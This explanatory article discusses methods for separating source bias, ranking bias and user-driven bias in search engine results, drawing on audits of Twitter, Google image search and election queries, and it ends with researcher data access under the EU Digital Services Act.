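These figures are dated because they describe Twitter years before it became X. The data feed did not deliver every tweet, and about a quarter of the tweets in the search results were missing from the researchers' collection. The scores also measure the partisanship of authors rather than of their tweets, and the two had little or no relation when a tweet was only weakly partisan.

### An example with women in parliament

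The same method works for gender if the score is the share of women in each picture. In an invented parliament, for example, women hold 35 per cent of the seats.

| | Women's share | Change from the row above | Where the change comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | | |
| Seats in parliament | 35% | −15 points | Politics |
| Relevant images on the web | 30% | −5 points | Source material |
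| Image results | 20% | −10 points | Ranking |

Women's share of the results is 30 percentage points below half. Fifteen of those points are there because voters and parties elected fewer women than men, five because publishers posted fewer pictures of women than women's share of seats would suggest, and ten because of the search engine. Without the figure for pictures on the web, an auditor would know only that women's share of the results was 15 points below their share of seats, and could not tell whether publishers or the engine had caused the difference.

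The ten points from ranking can come from both which pictures the engine selects and where it places them. Suppose that women are 24 per cent of the people on the page, but 20 per cent once higher pictures count for more. Then six of the points come from selecting fewer pictures of women, and four come from placing those pictures lower.

The subtraction counts everything that happens between the web and the results page as ranking, including the effect of users' clicks. It therefore isolates source skew but does not separate ranking skew from user-driven skew.

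The measured ranking skew also depends on which images count as relevant. On Twitter, a tweet simply counted if it contained the query words. For a parliament, a researcher could count only pictures of members, or every picture on a page that mentions the chamber, including those of staff and visitors. If women made up 35 per cent of the first set and 30 per cent of the second, a results page with 20 per cent women would have a skew of 15 points against the first set and 10 against the second.

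### The missing figure in the Swiss audit

In the Swiss study, women were 42.5 per cent of the candidates and 38.7 per cent of the people in Google's pictures in the first wave, a gap of 3.8 points. Rohrbach and colleagues did not measure women's share of the relevant pictures on the web, so researchers cannot tell how much of the gap came from the available pictures and how much from Google's ranking. Every row in this table fits their results.

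| If women's share of the web pictures was | Source contributed | Ranking contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | 0 | −3.8 points |
| 38.7% | −3.8 points | 0 |
| 35.0% | −7.5 points | +3.7 points |

Pictures of candidates for the European Parliament give a rough idea of the likely range. Women made up a smaller share of the pictures than of the candidates, by about two percentage points on the candidates' own accounts and about seven in the news. If the Swiss material were similar, women would make up between 35.5 and 40.5 per cent of it, and Google's ranking could have lowered their share by up to about two points or raised it by up to about three. This range includes zero, so the audit gives no good reason to think that ranking caused the gap, but it does not rule that out.

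Rohrbach and colleagues call for a baseline for each politician that separates how politicians present themselves, how the media and search engines represent them, and the political context. They describe this as essential but challenging.

### When errors cancel

The share of women in image results can match their share of seats even if both the source material and the ranking are skewed. In the Norwegian example, women's share of press coverage was 13 points below their 38 per cent share of the seats, and an engine that showed 38 per cent women offset that difference. An audit that compared the results with the seats would find no gap.

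In Twitter search results for Rick Santorum, the source tweets leaned Democratic by 0.18, but the ranking moved the results 0.22 the other way, leaving an almost neutral output score of −0.04. A researcher who saw only the results would have concluded that neither the tweets nor the ranking had a lean.

The August 2023 parliament audit could be a similar case, because Rohrbach and colleagues found that search results roughly matched the seats, but they did not have the figure for the web.

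When two errors cancel, the user still sees an accurate page, which is enough for some purposes. But a change in Google's ranking or in newspapers' choice of pictures would end that accuracy.

### Estimating the web from the results

Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Search bias quantification*, a later version of the Twitter study, that it is infeasible to gather all the relevant links for a web search. They suggest instead comparing engines that work on similar material. They also suggest estimating the input from the results, by taking a plain average over many snapshots or over a much longer list of results.

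If women are 20 per cent of the people in the first ten pictures but 30 per cent in the first 200, the engine has placed pictures of women lower than they would be in a random order. Researchers can make this comparison without access to the index, and they could run it on the Swiss and parliament data if they kept the position of each picture. Most of the published image figures from those audits are plain averages, which don't show order.

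The estimate doesn't account for pictures that the engine never returned. If Google left most photographs of women out of all 200 results, the long list would have few women too, and the researcher would mistake a skew in selection for a skew in the source. The method therefore tends to miss problems with selection, though it does detect problems with order.

### Adjusting for incumbency and party

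The Swiss study adjusts for incumbency, so its gender gap in media source prominence cannot arise just because more of the men already sat in parliament. But the remaining gap doesn't measure ranking skew, because it still includes differences the model leaves out, such as the amount of press coverage. Pradel's comparison of Google's suggestions with Wikipedia goes further because it covers the same politicians in both, but it cannot isolate the ranking either.

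Adjustment can also remove skew that a researcher wants to find. Suppose 10 per cent of male candidates and 5 per cent of female candidates already hold a seat. News is about 19 points more prominent for sitting members, so incumbency alone would produce a gap of about one point between men and women. Adjusting for incumbency removes that point from the estimate, but the gap remains in the results voters see. If Google ranked news about sitting members higher than the amount of coverage justified, part of that point would be ranking skew, but it would appear in the model as an effect of incumbency.

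### Comparing engines that search much the same web

If two engines search the same web and return different results, the web alone cannot explain the difference. *Representativeness and face-ism* used 240 virtual agents in Britain and the United States to search Google, Bing, Yandex and Baidu in March 2021 and collect the first 100 images for each query. The table shows women's share of the single-face images, calculated from the published odds ratios.

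| Engine | "person" | "intelligent person" |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 30% |
| Bing | 32% | 28% |
| Yandex | 17% | 24% |
| Baidu | 68% | 46% |

Women's share of image results for "person" differs by 21 points between Google and Bing. If both drew on the same pictures, at least one must differ from women's share of those pictures by ten points or more. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which one. If half of those pictures show women, Google is close to the source and Bing underrepresents women, but if a third do, Bing is close and Google overrepresents them.

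The assumption that search engines draw on the same web is weakest for Yandex and Baidu, which mainly serve Russia and China and may index a different mix of English-language pages. Google and Bing also crawl the web separately. If an engine indexes fewer pages from some publishers, that is partly its own doing, but any resulting gap would come from crawling rather than ranking.

Agreement between engines is also hard to interpret. Google and Bing differ by only two points for "intelligent person". Both may reflect a web in which pictures with those words mostly show men, or both may favour the same large websites.

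A cleaner comparison uses two rankings from one company. Kulshrestha and colleagues compared Twitter's "top" and "news" results for the same Republican candidates, assuming that both drew on the same tweets. The average score was −0.11 for "top" and +0.08 for "news", so Twitter's choice of ranking changed which party the results favoured. But the researchers scored the two sets by different methods, which may explain some of the difference.

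### Changing the words of a query

Researchers can also keep the engine the same and change the query slightly. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington found too few women in image results for several occupations, including "CEO". Google later said it had fixed the problem. Yunhe Feng, Chirag Shah and their colleagues at the same university tested this claim in a study they presented in 2022. They searched for ten occupations on Google, Baidu, Naver (a South Korean engine) and Yandex, with and without an extra term such as "United States". They compared the share of women in the top 200 images for each search with US employment statistics.

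The share of women in Google's results matched the statistics for "CEO", but the results for "CEO United States" showed fewer women. Adding a term also changed the other engines' results, though the affected occupations varied. Including more of the 200 images sometimes removed the gap.

The audit of four engines found the same pattern for Google. Women's share was about half for "person" but fell to 30 per cent for "intelligent person". *Representativeness and face-ism* therefore calls Google's debiasing superficial.

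If Google had changed its ranking in general, or if the web had become more balanced, the longer queries should have improved too. The results therefore suggest a narrow correction for well-known queries, but they don't prove it, since neither team observed Google making one. The extra words also change which pictures match. "CEO United States" may bring up lists of people who run the largest American companies, while "CEO" may bring up stock photographs that advertisers chose for their variety.

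The Twitter data illustrate this difficulty, because there the researchers could see what a change of wording did at each stage.

| Search on Twitter | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| "republican debate" | +0.27 | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| "rep debate" | +0.40 | −0.09 | +0.31 |

Both phrases refer to the same event. Tweets with the longer phrase leaned less Democratic than tweets with the shorter one, but a researcher who saw only the search results would guess the opposite, because the ranking shifted the two sets of results in opposite directions.

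Even so, the "CEO" test is evidence that the engine's choices matter. Google could return a representative set of chief executives from the existing web, so the web's content alone does not explain an unrepresentative one. If Google has also corrected obvious queries such as "senator", an audit of politicians that used only those queries would measure the corrections and miss the ordinary ranking. The parliament audits used phrases such as "senate person", which are probably too unusual for Google to have corrected individually.

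### How much depends on what users type

Researchers can test for user-driven skew by comparing the words that different people type. In *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020) asked people in California, Ohio and Texas which terms they would use to look up a candidate for the US Senate. They kept the answers of 1,045 people who called themselves liberal or conservative, and ran 1,878 different queries on Google the day before the election.

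For the Democratic candidate in California, conservatives supplied 195 different queries and liberals 170, with 29 in common. Dividing 29 by 170, the size of the smaller set, gives an overlap of 0.17. The pages Google returned overlapped much more, at 0.44. Across the six candidates, the average overlap was 0.17 for queries and 0.45 for pages.

When Trielli and Diakopoulos counted websites instead of single pages, the results for liberals and conservatives overlapped almost completely. The correlation between how often each site appeared for the two groups was 0.985, and it was still 0.970 without the queries that both groups had used. On average, ten websites accounted for 54 per cent of all the results for a candidate.

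Wording therefore made little difference to which sites people saw, but the study does not show why. Trielli and Diakopoulos suggest that few websites may cover every candidate, which would be a feature of the source material. Alternatively, only a few websites may meet Google's standards, which would be a feature of the ranking.

More than half of the queries contained only the candidate's name or a description of the election. This supports the Swiss audit's use of plain name searches, although survey respondents may not type what they would type at home.

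In *Search engines in polarized media environment*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and colleagues (2025) sent Democratic, Republican and neutral queries about the 2024 US presidential election to Google and Bing from several US states. Both engines favoured left-leaning media overall, but how much depended on the party in the query. Bruns (2026), in *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election*, reports from a conference talk on the project that right-leaning sources were prominent for Republican queries and left-leaning ones for Democratic and neutral queries. The query affected the results more than "system-side factors" did, except in the block of news stories that Google adds to the page.

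In that comparison, Makhortykh and colleagues used "system-side factors" to mean the searcher's location and changes over time. They did not vary the ranking formula, so their result does not show that wording matters more than ranking. The queries were also mainly politicians' names. A search for Donald Trump may return more right-leaning sources because those outlets write more about him (source skew) or because Google ranks them higher for that name.

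The two studies are compatible because Trielli and Diakopoulos compared differently worded searches about the same candidate, while Makhortykh and colleagues compared searches about different people. Changing the person changes the relevant material far more than adding "bio" or "polls" to a name does.

People also differ in what they do with the results. In Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of a study of search and browsing, says that Google showed polarising sites about equally to people with different politics, and that engagement with those sites depended largely on a person's outlook. If the same is true of gender, male and female politicians could rank equally and still receive unequal clicks.

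### Running a known ranking system on a fixed collection

People who build search systems can directly test whether bias comes from the source material or the ranking, because they have the whole collection and can change the ranker. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026), a review of research on search, gives the example of a search for "football players" that returns only men. The collection may contain mostly men, or the algorithm may rank men higher. With a fixed collection, a researcher can count the women in it and then see where the ranker places them.

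Kulshrestha and colleagues did a simple version of this. They re-ranked the tweets they had collected by a single known rule, with the most retweeted first, and then made a separate ranking by number of favourites.

| Search on Twitter | Twitter's ranking | Most retweeted first | Most favourited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey Graham | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.56 |
| Jeb Bush | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
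| Hillary Clinton | +0.18 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Martin O'Malley | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

For most queries, the simple rules produced a ranking bias close to that of Twitter's own system, so the popularity of tweets could explain much of Twitter's ranking bias. More Democrats than Republicans tweeted about Graham and Bush, but the Republicans' tweets were more popular. Much of the bias that the subtraction attributed to ranking may therefore have come from users' retweets and favourites. The match was poorer for O'Malley and a few others, so Twitter's ranking probably used other signals too.

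Other researchers have applied the design to gender. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) reports tests of image search models whose workings are open to inspection. Some were trained on a specialised collection of images and others on very large collections gathered from the internet. Both kinds could return unequal numbers of men and women for queries that did not mention gender. The study also tested two remedies, changing how a new model is trained and adjusting the output of an existing one.

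The University of Washington team also tested remedies by reordering the images it had collected. One method shuffled them at random, a second took account of each image's relevance, and a third used the employment statistics as a target. All three reduced large gaps, such as the one for "CEO United States", but only the third reduced small ones, such as the one for "truck driver United States". Because the images stayed the same, any change in the gap came from their order.

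The design can also locate the stage at which a ranker acquires a preference. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines whether dense retrievers, models that match queries and documents by meaning instead of by shared words, prefer AI-written text to equivalent text written by people. The researchers measured this preference at successive stages of training and traced it mainly to fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from examples of good search results. The strength of the preference depended on which collection of examples they used. A similar study could look for the stage at which an image model starts to favour men.

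These experiments show that a ranker can add skew to a fixed collection, and how large that skew can be, but they do not identify what Google does. Google uses different models, a far bigger collection and the behaviour of billions of searchers, so the size of the effect in a laboratory is a poor estimate of its size on Google's results page.

### What outsiders cannot see

Researchers outside Google don't have its index, so they cannot calculate the average for the material that matched a query and subtract it from the results. They also lack the click records needed to separate ranking skew from user-driven skew. Even if they can measure a skew, they cannot explain it without knowing the ranking signals and their weights. Kulshrestha and colleagues add that many modern systems rank everything in one step, with no separate list of matching items. For such a system, even the company's engineers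 would have to decide what counts as the input.

European Union law may give researchers access to search engines' internal data. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google and Bing. Article 40 allows researchers to request internal data if a national regulator has first approved them and their project. The project must concern "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and discrimination. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The act also requires the companies to give qualified researchers access to data that is already public.

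*Representativeness and face-ism*, published the year the law was adopted, predicted that such access would help researchers find out whether crawling, indexing or ranking is the most biased part of search. The act does not guarantee this, because a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and Google would probably make that argument about its ranking signals. The risks must also arise within the EU, so a study of only the Swiss elections or the US House would not qualify, but a study of a German or French election could.

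To measure ranking skew, researchers need the results Google showed for a query and a random sample of the pictures or pages its system treated as matches. They do not need Google's ranking formula, and Google could supply this data without revealing it.
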